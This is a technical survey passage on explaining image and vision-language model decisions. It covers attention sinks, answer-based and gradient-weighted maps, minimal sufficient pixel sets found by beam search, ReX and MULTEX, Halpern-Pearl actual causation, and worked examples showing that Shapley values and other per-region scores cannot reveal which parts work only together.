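- Bright patches in an attention map don't always have high norms. In DINOv2-L, a patch can dominate the attention map while its output vector is unremarkable.

Neither the size of a model nor the norms of its vectors can therefore guarantee that a bright patch marks something relevant.

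### Attention sinks in vision-language models

Language models also give much of their attention to tokens with little content, which researchers call attention sinks. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token receives the most attention in 98 per cent of heads, according to Su and colleagues. A common explanation is that softmax weights must add to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

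Vision-language models contain a language model, and in many of them some image tokens become sinks too. Each image token covers a patch or a small block of patches. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested ten models on questions about small details, using images with a box around the relevant object. They counted an image token as a sink if it was outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over all tokens.

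In seven of the ten models, the sinks held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest. Pixtral-12B averaged one sink per image, which held 76 per cent. This share seems to depend largely on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks held 2 per cent of the attention within the image in one and 24 per cent in the other.

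The researchers found that the keys of these image tokens point in almost the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91 to 97 per cent of the attention within the image. To remove the sinks, they set the component of each sink's key in the text sink's direction to the median for the image.

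In four of the models, the attention that the sinks lost returned to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. Attention to the relevant object stayed about the same. The answers matched the original ones in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

Like the patch of sky, the sinks had little effect because their values were small. They held 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the size of the attention output. The weight went back to the text sink, so the weights on the other patches didn't grow as they would if the sky were removed from the example.

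The edit raised the share of images in which the image token with the most attention was on the relevant object from zero to between 16 and 72 per cent, depending on the model. This happened because the sinks no longer received more attention than the object, not because the object gained attention. In a further test, the researchers forced the freed attention onto the image. The object then received up to 2.6 times as much attention, but accuracy didn't improve.

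The maps still contained information about the object after the sinks were removed. Zhang and colleagues used the maps to choose a part of the image to crop, enlarge and give back to the model. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object in 78 per cent of cases with the original map and in 10 per cent with the cleaned map.

Gemma-4 models were an exception. Most of their layers attend only to nearby tokens, so the text sink is often out of range. Their image sinks have values of ordinary size, and editing them changed the output. Whether a large weight on a background patch is important may therefore depend on the model.

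Attention also tends to concentrate at the edges of images, where photographers seldom put their main subject. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports this pattern for 1,800 image-question pairs in four vision-language models.

### More dependence with the same attention

In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a model can become more dependent on an object while its attention map stays almost the same. They studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They covered the target object with the image's average colour and measured how much this changed the internal state from which the model generates an action. In the model π0.5, the effect grew through the early and middle layers but shrank near the output.

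The paper's method for counteracting this decline, STAR, replaces each layer's update in the last third of the layers with a running average of recent updates, so that information about the object carries over from earlier layers. It doesn't alter the attention maps directly or retrain the model.

With STAR, covering the object changed the internal state in layer 18 by 8.7 per cent of its original size, compared with 5.6 per cent without STAR. The effect relative to covering a similar number of other pixels also rose, from 1.8 times without STAR to 2.0 times with it, so the model hadn't just become more sensitive to any damage to the image. Gradients of the predicted action also fell more on the object with STAR in all five groups of tasks.

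The attention maps with and without STAR nevertheless looked alike, and the share of attention on the object was similar in every layer. This is understandable, because STAR changes what happens to information after attention has gathered it. An attention map therefore can't establish how much an action depends on an object, even if it correctly shows where the information came from.

The effect on the robot's success was small. In simulation, π0.5's average success rate rose from 48.2 to 50.1 per cent, and a real robot put a pear in a bowl in 19 of 40 attempts, up from 17. The argument about attention maps relies on the measured change in the internal state, not on these results.

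### Testing attention against the model's answers

*AnswerMap* (2026) compares attention with a map made entirely from a model's answers. The method cuts an image into eight rows and eight columns and prompts the model with each strip separately to answer whether it contains the object. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column. If the probability is 0.9 for the second row and 0.8 for the third column, the cell where they cross scores 0.72. Because the model sees each strip alone, the map approximately measures sufficiency, meaning whether a strip is enough by itself for the model to answer "yes".

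In one test, the model had to point to the thing described. A map's score was the probability that it ranked the place the model chose above a random one, so chance was 0.5. Across 800 descriptions with Qwen3-VL-4B, AnswerMap scored 0.82, while attention from the best layer scored 0.38. Much of the attention was on attention sinks and barely moved when the description changed. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, attention scored 0.63. The test favours AnswerMap somewhat, since both the map and the pointing are answers from the same model about where something is.

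A second test greyed out the eight highest-scoring of 64 cells and counted how often a correct answer changed. TextVQA questions are about text in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and their relations. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed in Qwen3-VL-4B. Occlusion, included for comparison, covers one cell at a time and records the effect.

| Map used to choose the cells | TextVQA | GQA |
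|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On GQA, the cells with the most attention mattered no more than random ones. On TextVQA, attention from the best layer did better than chance, but rollout barely did. These results count against common ways of drawing attention maps, but the test didn't include the heads that Kang and colleagues selected or maps without sinks, so it isn't direct evidence against either.

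AnswerMap has its own difficulty with more than one object. If matching birds are in the top left and bottom right corners, their rows and columns also cross in the other two corners, so the map highlights those corners too.

Attention may also be more reliable for some images than for others. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 paper by Xurui Song and colleagues, which found that the faithfulness of attention varies between inputs and that often none of the attended regions is individually necessary. If the regions are redundant, no single one would be necessary even if the model used all of them, so a deletion test that removes one region at a time could make a correct map look wrong.

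Attention can affect a model's accuracy even when its pattern doesn't predict whether an answer is correct. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found practically no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct. Yet masking the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deeper layers of vision-language models often focus on the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. In those cases, the map correctly locates the evidence but is misleading about what determined the answer.

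### Weighting by gradients and choosing heads

Defenders of attention maps can reply that most of this evidence concerns crude maps, which average all the heads and treat every weight alike. One improvement is to multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight. This would correct the map in the sky example, because changing the weight on a patch whose value is almost zero barely affects the output.

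Ayyar and colleagues combined this idea with a filter that keeps only weights well above the average for their attention head. On photographs of Mexican buildings, they progressively removed the highest-scoring parts of each image and measured how much of the class score remained on average. A lower result means the map found parts that mattered more to the class score. Ordinary rollout scored 0.345, the filter alone 0.323, and the filter with gradients 0.282. The improvement is modest compared with the variation between images, which had standard deviations of about 0.15 to 0.18.

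*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) builds its maps for vision-language models by adding up the gradients with respect to the attention weights. It gives more influence to heads whose strongest gradient falls on the image rather than the text, and it discounts words such as "the", which depend mainly on the preceding text. These two filters raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.16 to 96.12 on a set of questions with annotated objects. But the final map consists of gradients, not attention weights, so this result does little to show that attention weights themselves locate the object.

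Weighting attention by gradients doesn't remove the problem of sinks either. In *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026), when the peak of an averaged attention map missed the object, it was on a sink in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. For a gradient-weighted method, the figure was 71 to 98 per cent. Masking the sinks raised the share of averaged maps that pointed to the right object by 13 to 50 percentage points.

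The other improvement is to use only certain heads. Many researchers choose them by measuring how much attention each head gives to an annotated object. This assumes that the model uses the annotated object, which is part of what the map was supposed to show. It also decides in advance what counts as the object. A researcher who uses outlines of whole birds will favour heads whose maps cover whole birds, and one who uses outlines of beaks may choose different heads from the same model.

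In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested whether a model needs the heads that such scores select. They made 12 selections of 100 heads each in Qwen3-VL-8B, varying the question type, the images, and the tokens whose attention they measured. Changing only the tokens typically replaced about half of the selected heads, although every selection was meant to find heads that attend to the relevant region.

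The researchers then blocked each set of heads from attending to the image and compared the loss with that from blocking random heads in the same layers. The results were clearest for requests such as "Find the truck", when the heads had been chosen by the attention from the words of the request. Blocking these heads lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.12, while blocking random heads had almost no effect. For every set chosen by the attention from the last token in the prompt, at least one of the random sets it was compared with did as much damage or more.

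Some heads selected by their attention are therefore necessary for the model's answers, but a head's attention alone doesn't establish that it is necessary. Kadir and Sonntag also directed the selected heads towards the part of the image with the correct answer, but this influenced the answers no more than directing random heads did.

Kang and colleagues avoided the circularity of choosing heads by their fit to annotated objects, but they didn't test whether the models needed the heads they found. Their method instead assumes that the patches of an object are close together. This is reasonable for finding a single bird, but if an answer depended on a beak and a separate feeder, a head that attended to both would have two clusters. This would give it higher entropy than a head that attended only to the beak, so the method would be less likely to select it.

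## The view that the right answer is a set of regions

A model's answer may depend on several separate regions together, and different combinations of regions may produce the same answer. The model might label a photograph "hummingbird" when only the beak and the feeder are visible, and also when only a wing is visible. Some researchers therefore think that a single map is the wrong form of explanation, and that we should look for sets of regions where each set is enough to produce the output.

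*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares such a classifier to a logical formula, in this example "(beak and feeder) or wing". A heatmap might highlight all three parts, but it wouldn't show that the wing alone is enough, whereas the beak must appear with the feeder.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

Shitole and colleagues divide an image into 49 patches, in seven rows and seven columns. To test a set of patches, they hide the others, either by setting their pixels to zero or by blurring them heavily, and run the classifier on what is left. If x is the whole image, N is a set of its patches and f is the class score as a probability, then N is a minimal sufficient explanation if it meets two conditions:

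- f(N) ≥ 0.9 f(x), so the set alone keeps at least 90 per cent of the original score
- f(n) < 0.9 f(x) for every smaller set n contained in N, so the set has no patches to spare.

In the earlier hummingbird example, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.90, or 0.81, and the beak and feeder together pass with 0.88. The same photograph can have minimal explanations of different sizes, such as one of three patches and another of eight, as long as the larger doesn't contain the smaller.

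There are about 563 trillion ways to choose a set from 49 patches, far too many to test. The researchers use a beam search, which builds up a few promising sets at once:

1. Make an attribution map of the image with an existing method, and average its scores over each patch.
2. Take the highest-scoring patches as the first sets, with one patch in each. The number of sets kept at any time is the beam width, which ranged from 3 to 15.
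3. Extend each set in 15 ways, by adding in turn each of the 15 highest-scoring patches that it doesn't yet contain.
4. Run the classifier on all the extended sets, and keep those with the highest class scores, up to the beam width.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the sets meet the conditions for an explanation.

With a beam width of 3, each round takes 45 runs of the classifier, so building sets of ten patches takes about 400.

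The search showed that a small part of an image is often enough. With VGGNet, an older convolutional network, about 80 per cent of ImageNet images had an explanation of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the image. When the researchers picked patches with the heatmap methods Grad-CAM or I-GOS, ten patches were enough for only about half of the images.

How many explanations an image has depends on how much two sets of patches can overlap and still count separately. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary of the team's work, reports that about 30 per cent of images had more than one explanation when two sets could share at most one patch. This agrees with the original paper, where, with the widest beam, 59 per cent of images had one explanation and 31 per cent had between two and five. When the sets could share no patches, only 18 per cent had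 between two and five. The original paper also gives averages of about five explanations per image when sets could share one patch and two when they could share none, but these averages are too high to fit its percentages.

For most images, then, the search found only one explanation. A heatmap may still be inadequate for these images, because the patches in that explanation may work only in combination.

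### Structured attention graphs

Shitole and colleagues display the sets in a diagram called a structured attention graph. The program selects three explanations that share as few patches as possible and puts them at the top. Below each one, it draws every set that results from removing one patch, together with its class score. It continues removing patches one at a time and ends a branch once the score falls below 40 per cent. A large drop in the score means the removed patch mattered in that combination.

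One graph explains why VGGNet labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". A fence on the coast looked like a cart, and the water reflected it. The fence and its reflection together scored more than 83 per cent and the fence alone scored 52 per cent, but the reflection alone wasn't enough for the label. A heatmap could highlight both, but the graph also shows that the reflection strengthened the evidence from the fence but couldn't replace it.

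In a user study, 60 students predicted which of two partly covered versions of an image would get the higher score for the original label. Those who saw graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM, both close to guessing. They also took about 70 per cent longer, according to the later summary. The task suited the graphs because it involved covering parts of an image and used images with several explanations. The study doesn't show that graphs help as much with images that have only one explanation, which are the majority.

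### Compositional and disjunctive models

Removing a patch from a minimal explanation always takes the score below the threshold, but the drop may be small or large. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) used this difference to compare types of network in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They defined a sub-explanation as any set of patches left after removing some from an explanation, and counted the sub-explanations that kept at least half of the full image's score.

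A network with many sub-explanations is compositional. Its confidence depends on several parts together, so losing one part lowers the score only partly. A disjunctive network needs fewer patches to reach high confidence, and any of several different sets is enough, as in a logical formula with many "or"s. Both kinds can recognise a partly hidden object, the compositional network because most of the evidence remains and the disjunctive one because another set may still be visible.

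The table gives per-image averages over 5,000 ImageNet photographs for some of the networks. The number of explanations is higher than in the earlier study partly because it includes sets that share many patches.

| Network | Explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
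| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The transformers Swin-T and DeiT-S were compositional, as was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers. Ordinary convolutional networks were more disjunctive, as were distilled transformers, which learn partly by imitating a convolutional network. ResNet50, an older convolutional network, fits this pattern less well because it had fewer alternative sets than either of the ordinary transformers in the table.

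Large sets inflate the last column, since a set of eight patches contains 254 smaller sets and a set of six contains only 62. But average size can't explain the whole difference, because ConvNeXt-T had nine times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50-C2 even though its explanations were almost as small.

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and Swin with one design feature changed at a time. Limiting each unit to a smaller area of the image reduced the number of sub-explanations by about 40 per cent. Changing the type of normalisation, which keeps a network's internal activity within a workable range, reduced it by almost a further 80 per cent. In Swin, for example, replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced the number from 4,276 to 943. Batch normalisation rescales each learned feature separately, and the researchers suggest that this allows a few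 strong features to dominate the output. The changes didn't make the networks less accurate.

These are trends over thousands of photographs. Jiang and colleagues caution that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular image, and that different networks often use similar features. We therefore can't infer from a model being a Swin transformer whether it needed the beak and the feeder together in one photograph.

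### Actual causes and responsibility

The 90 per cent threshold is a convention. Another group of researchers starts from a general theory of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply to images. In this theory, a causal model M consists of variables and equations that say how they depend on one another, and a context u fixes the outside circumstances. According to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

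- X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation, written (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, φ would have been false if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
- No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

X can be one variable or several. When W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test.

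Holding variables fixed matters when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. The same reasoning would make the scene a cause of the experience in Lewis's case of the idle censor.

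The degree of responsibility is 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| and |W| are the sizes of the two sets, chosen to be as small as possible. A cause that needs more variables therefore has lower responsibility. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives an example of a classifier with four binary inputs. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), changing the first value alone changes the label, so its responsibility is 1. Changing the second value changes the label only if the third and fourth change too, so its responsibility is 1/3. Bertossi treats the second value as the cause and puts the third and fourth in W. The modified definition doesn't allow this, because the variables in W must keep their actual values. It would instead count all three values together as one cause, provided that no smaller group of them changes the label, and the responsibility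 would again be 1/3.

### From causes to explanations

An actual cause is something that would have to change for the label to disappear. An explanation, as Chockler and Halpern define it, is something that is enough to produce the label. They define it relative to a set of contexts, which for a photograph can be the original and every version of it with some parts covered. X = x explains the label if it meets these conditions:

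- Setting X to x produces the label in every context in the set.
- Wherever X = x and the label both occur, some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of the label.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.
- X = x and the label occur together in at least one of the contexts.

A photograph of a cat might have three explanations: the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, and the front paws and fur. Chockler and Halpern think each is acceptable by itself, and criticise an earlier definition that would count only all of these parts together. If no other set of parts is sufficient for the label, removing the label means covering at least one part from each explanation, for example the ears, the tail and the front paws. Those three parts are then an actual cause, although they don't form any of the explanations.

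Sometimes even a single explanation has to cover many separate places. If a classifier reports "no tumour" for a brain scan, a good explanation would include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour at each, so a map with one bright region couldn't explain that answer.

### How ReX approximates an explanation

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents ReX, a program that searches for explanations of this kind. ReX uses a simpler definition of a sufficient set of pixels, the basic one from Kelly and Chockler, so it masks the rest of the image completely and doesn't test every possible covering. The two definitions agree if showing more of the image never removes the label.

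The simpler definition still fits the theory of actual causes, but it starts from a completely masked image instead of an unmasked one. A completely masked image normally doesn't get the label "hummingbird". The masks over the beak and feeder are an actual cause of that if removing all of them brings the label back and removing only some of them doesn't. Each pixel's responsibility is then one divided by the number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains it.

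ReX can't calculate this exactly for a whole photograph, so it approximates it:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles, and run the classifier on every combination of them with the rest masked.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility. If one is enough by itself, it gets 1, and if two are enough only together, each gets 1/2.
3. Divide the responsible rectangles into four again and repeat the test. If two work only together, keep one fully visible while dividing the other, and then swap them.
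4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat the process from other random divisions, 20 times by default, and average the results into a map.
6. Starting with the pixels of highest responsibility, reveal them one at a time until the classifier gives the original label.

ReX therefore makes an attribution map too, but uses it only to guide the search. In a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, the map had peaks on both sides of the person. The rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus". The front tyre apparently wasn't enough on its own, because the explanation containing it also included a tiny piece of the rear tyre.

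On ImageNet, the explanations covered on average 3.3 per cent of the image for ResNet50, 2.9 per cent for ConvNeXt-Large and 16.9 per cent for the transformer ViT-B/32. Chockler and colleagues also compared explanations with outlines people drew around objects in two other image collections. For ResNet50, about 62 per cent of an average explanation lay inside the outlines in one collection and about 64 per cent in the other.

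### Extracting several explanations

The last step of ReX produces only one set of pixels. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes an extension, MULTEX, that searches for more. It places a circular "searchlight" at random on the image and shows the classifier only the pixels inside it. If the classifier doesn't return the original label, MULTEX enlarges the circle a few times and then moves it towards an area of higher responsibility. Once the label appears, it removes the unnecessary pixels. After many such searches, it selects as many explanations as it can within a chosen limit on overlap. For one photograph of a starfish, the responsibility map had four separate peaks, each of which gave an explanation.

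The researchers compared MULTEX with the beam search on 3,923 ImageNet images, using ResNet50 and allowing no overlap. When an explanation had to keep 90 per cent of the original score, the beam search found more than one for 30 per cent of the images and MULTEX for 48 per cent. When an explanation only had to keep the original label ranked first, MULTEX found more than one for 92 per cent. How common multiple explanations are therefore depends largely on what counts as sufficient.

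Chockler, Kelly and Kroening prefer to require that the original label stay in first place, because a set of regions can keep 90 per cent of a low score while another label overtakes it. They also offer an optional score threshold. With the 90 per cent threshold, 6 per cent of the ImageNet explanations found by beam search had a different label in first place. Neither rule is clearly better for finding what the model used, since the 90 per cent threshold can accept a set that changes the label, and the first-place rule can accept a set that removes nearly all the model's confidence in the label.

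### Comparing minimal sets across models

If a photograph had one natural unit, we might expect good classifiers to agree on it. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to find the highest-ranked minimal pixel set for 15 models on 1,000 ImageNet images. The average size ranged from about 5 per cent of the image for the largest ConvNeXt and EVA models to about 25 per cent for the Inception models, an older convolutional family. Sizes also differed between models within most families. Sets for wrong labels were only about 2.6 percentage points larger than those for correct ones.

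The sets also had little overlap. On a scale where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets, pairs of the best models from the five families scored between 0.14 and 0.30. For a photograph of a seashell, most of the sets clustered on the upper part of the shell, but the set for ResNet152 was entirely elsewhere.

This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it may seem, because Kelly and colleagues compared only one set per model and acknowledged that an image may have several. Two models could accept both the beak and the wing but rank them differently, and the comparison would then show no overlap.

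Two models can also pick out similar regions but name different objects. For a photograph of a room, a ConvNeXt model and an EVA model had very similar sets of regions, but ConvNeXt gave the label "television" and EVA gave "home theater". The same pixels could represent a single appliance or part of a larger arrangement.

### Too many sets and an incomplete search

One objection is that the number of explanations can grow combinatorially. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening prove that an image with n pixels can have as many as C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), the number of ways to choose half of them. That is about 63 trillion for a grid of only 49 patches. A classifier that detects whether at least half of an image's pixels are green would reach this limit on a completely green image, because any half of the pixels would be enough to explain the result.

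MULTEX found more than six separate explanations for only about 1 per cent of images. The researchers also say, citing Jiang and colleagues, that the beam search can find thousands for one image, but those thousands were sub-explanations. The average number of explanations was between 7 and 13 for every network in the main comparison.

Limiting overlap keeps the list short, but it can hide the model's real rule. For the green image, a program that allowed no overlap would report at most two halves, and a reader might think the model relied on those particular halves.

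A second difficulty is that the search is approximate. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set is an explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every classifier. The hard part is showing that no smaller set would be enough. The programs may therefore include unnecessary pixels or miss explanations.

The beam search could have particular trouble when an output depends on several parts together. If an output needs three patches and no two of them raise the score, a set with two of the right patches will score no higher than any other pair, and the search may discard it before adding the third. ReX starts with large rectangles that can contain all the parts, which helps, but the method depends on finding important pixels inside important rectangles. Its developers acknowledge that this could fail in principle but haven't seen it fail in practice.

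Defenders can reply that the approximation affects only some of the conclusions. Both programs test each set on the classifier itself, so any set they report as sufficient is sufficient, at least with the chosen baseline. Failing to find a second set is much weaker evidence, because one may still exist.

### Fragments that match no object

Even an exact search might not find anything a person would call an object. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "racket", and MULTEX found three explanations. Two included part of the tennis racket and scored about 0.23. The third, a piece of the player's shorts, scored 0.25. For a photograph of a ladybird, ReX found an explanation that covered less than 1 per cent of the image.

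Kelly and colleagues doubt that such small sets always explain much to a person. They avoid the word "explanation" for most of their paper and suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned the details of its training images too closely. An image with a few visible pixels on an empty background is also unlike any of the training photographs.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening regard the shorts as a success for their method because finding them exposed a mistake that a single explanation centred on the racket would have missed. This is a good reply if the purpose is to find out what the classifier accepts, but it gives up the assumption that this must be an object. We also can't tell from a fragment of shorts whether the model represents the racket or the player as a whole.

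It is also unclear whether the shorts contributed to the label in the original photograph, where the racket was visible too, or were only a backup, like Billy's rock. The theory of actual causes can distinguish these possibilities by holding intermediate events fixed, but ReX and MULTEX treat the classifier as a single step from pixels to label, so they have no such events to hold fixed. Looking inside the network might provide them, but the programs avoid this so that they can also work on proprietary models.

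## Can one score per region show that parts matter only together?

A single attribution map can't directly represent that two parts work only in combination, but the pattern of its scores might still indicate it. We can test this on small artificial models because we can calculate all their scores exactly. These calculations show that for some combinations, none of the usual maps show any sign of the combination.

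### The Shapley value

The comparison needs one more popular method besides gradients, deletions and integrated gradients. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. For an image, the players are the parts and the earnings are the class score. Starting from the baseline, we reveal the parts one at a time, record how much each raises the score when it appears, and average the results over every possible order. For part i out of n parts, the formula is

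φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, and f(S) is the class score when only the parts in S are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those parts appear before part i. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the image's class score minus the baseline's class score. SHAP, a widely used set of tools, applies Shapley values to machine learning models.

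### Two parts

Suppose a class score depends on a beak and a feeder. Let x₁ be 1 when the beak is present and 0 when it is absent, and let x₂ do the same for the feeder. Values in between represent a partly faded part, which the gradient methods require. Consider three possible models:

- conjunction, f = x₁x₂, which needs both parts
- redundancy, f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, for which either part is enough
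- addition, f = x₁/2 + x₂/2, in which each part contributes half the score regardless of the other.

All three models score 1 when both parts are present and 0 when neither is. With both present, the maps give these scores to the beak and the feeder:

| Model | Gradient | Single deletion | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
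| Redundancy | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Addition | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

In the conjunction, the derivative with respect to the beak equals x₂, which is 1 in the full image. Along the path that integrated gradients follow, x₂ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the derivative averages 1/2. The beak's Shapley value is also 1/2, because the beak adds 1 if it appears after the feeder and nothing if it appears before. In the redundant model, the beak adds 1 if it appears first and nothing if it appears second, so its Shapley value is again 1/2.

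Gradients and deletions distinguish the three models, but only if the reader sees the original scores. Normalising the highest score to 1 makes the gradient maps for conjunction and addition identical.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) explains why Shapley values don't distinguish the conjunction from the redundant model. We can divide any class score into an amount for each part alone and an extra amount for each combination. In the conjunction, each part alone gets 0 and the pair gets 1. In the redundant model, each part gets 1 and the pair gets −1, to correct for counting the same evidence twice. The Shapley value splits the pair's amount equally between the two parts, so each part scores 1/2 in both models (0 + 1/2 and 1 − 1/2). Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values are guaranteed to answer every question about a class of models only if none of the models has such combined effects.

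Choosing different scores doesn't solve the problem if we want them to add up correctly. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measures how far the sum of the scores for a set of features is from the actual effect of adding that set to an empty input. If we give the beak a score of a and the feeder a score of b, the errors for the conjunction are |a| for the beak alone, |b| for the feeder alone and |1 − a − b| for both. Their total is at least 1 whatever a and b are. A single score of 1 for the pair, with none for the separate parts, has no error. *Sum-of-Parts* proves similar lower bounds for larger products of features, and the computed bounds grew exponentially with the number of features.

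If a set has to keep 90 per cent of the score, minimal sufficient explanations don't distinguish conjunction from addition in the two-part case either, because the only minimal set for both is the beak with the feeder. But showing the beak alone gives a score of 0 for conjunction, 1 for redundancy and 1/2 for addition. A map of each part's score when shown alone therefore separates these three models, even after normalisation if we read it together with the deletion map.

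### Four parts

With four parts, even those two maps together can fail. Suppose the image also shows the bird's wing and a red flower, and the model gives the label if it has either the beak and the feeder or the wing and the flower. If the beak, feeder, wing and flower are parts 1 to 4, the class score is

f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₂x₃x₄

When all four parts are present, every part gets the same score:

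- Removing one part leaves the other pair complete, so every deletion score is 0.
- The derivative with respect to the beak is x₂ − x₂x₃x₄, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The other derivatives are 0 in the same way.
- Along the path of integrated gradients, the derivative is α − α³. Its average is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.
- The Shapley values add up to 1, and all four parts have equivalent roles, so each value is 1/4.
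- No part is enough alone, so a map of what each part achieves alone is also 0 everywhere.

Suppose the model instead needs either both the beak and wing or both the feeder and flower. The class score becomes x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ − x₁x₂x₃x₄, but none of these maps changes.

The two models nevertheless depend on the bird in opposite ways. In the original model, the beak and wing alone score 0, and hiding both removes the label. In the regrouped model, the beak and wing alone are enough for the label, but hiding them changes nothing, because the feeder and flower are also enough. The four regions get the same equal scores in both models, so the scores can't show whether a model needs the bird.

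The same problem affects any method that calculates its scores only from how the output depends on the parts and that swaps two parts' scores when their roles are swapped. In the original model, we can swap the beak with the feeder, or one whole pair with the other, without changing the function, so all four parts must get the same score. The regrouped model is the original with the feeder and wing swapped, so its parts must all get that same score.

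A method could avoid the tie by highlighting only one sufficient pair, but its map would then suggest that the other pair doesn't matter. This argument doesn't cover attention weights, because they also depend on a network's internal workings. But one weight per patch still doesn't specify how later layers combine the information from the four patches.

Lists of sets do show the difference:

| Sets | Original model | Regrouped model |
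|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | beak + feeder; wing + flower | beak + wing; feeder + flower |
| Minimal sets whose removal changes the output | beak + wing; beak + flower; feeder + wing; feeder + flower | beak + feeder; beak + flower; wing + feeder; wing + flower |

Each set in the bottom row takes one part from each sufficient pair, and either row is enough to recover the grouping.

### Giving scores to pairs

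Another way to show the grouping is to give a score to each pair of parts. The Shapley interaction index measures how much the presence of one part changes the contribution of another. For parts i and j, with a set S of other parts visible, the change is

Δ = f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, calculate the index by averaging Δ over all sets S of each size, and then averaging over the sizes. For the original four-part model, this gives:

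| Other parts visible | Beak and feeder | Beak and wing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 2/3 | −1/3 |

When the wing and flower are visible, the label is already certain, so adding the beak and feeder has no effect and their Δ is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. When the feeder and flower are visible, adding either the beak or the wing completes a pair, but adding both has no more effect than adding one, so Δ for the beak and wing is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

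The wing and flower also get 2/3, and the other three pairs that cross the groups also get −1/3. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) interprets positive values as parts that complement each other and negative values as redundancy, which fits this model. In the regrouped model, the beak and wing get 2/3, as do the feeder and flower.

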